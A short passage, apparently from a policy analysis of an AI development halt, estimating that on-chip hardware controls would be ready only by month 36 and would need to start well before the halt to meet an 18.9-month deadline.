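Strong on-chip controls could eventually reduce both costs, but they would come too late for every limit in the table if work on them began with the halt. The fastest estimate is two years of development and one of retrofitting, so they would be ready in month 36. To have them by month 18.9, companies would need to start about 17 months before the halt on the fastest estimate, and more than five years before it on the slowest.
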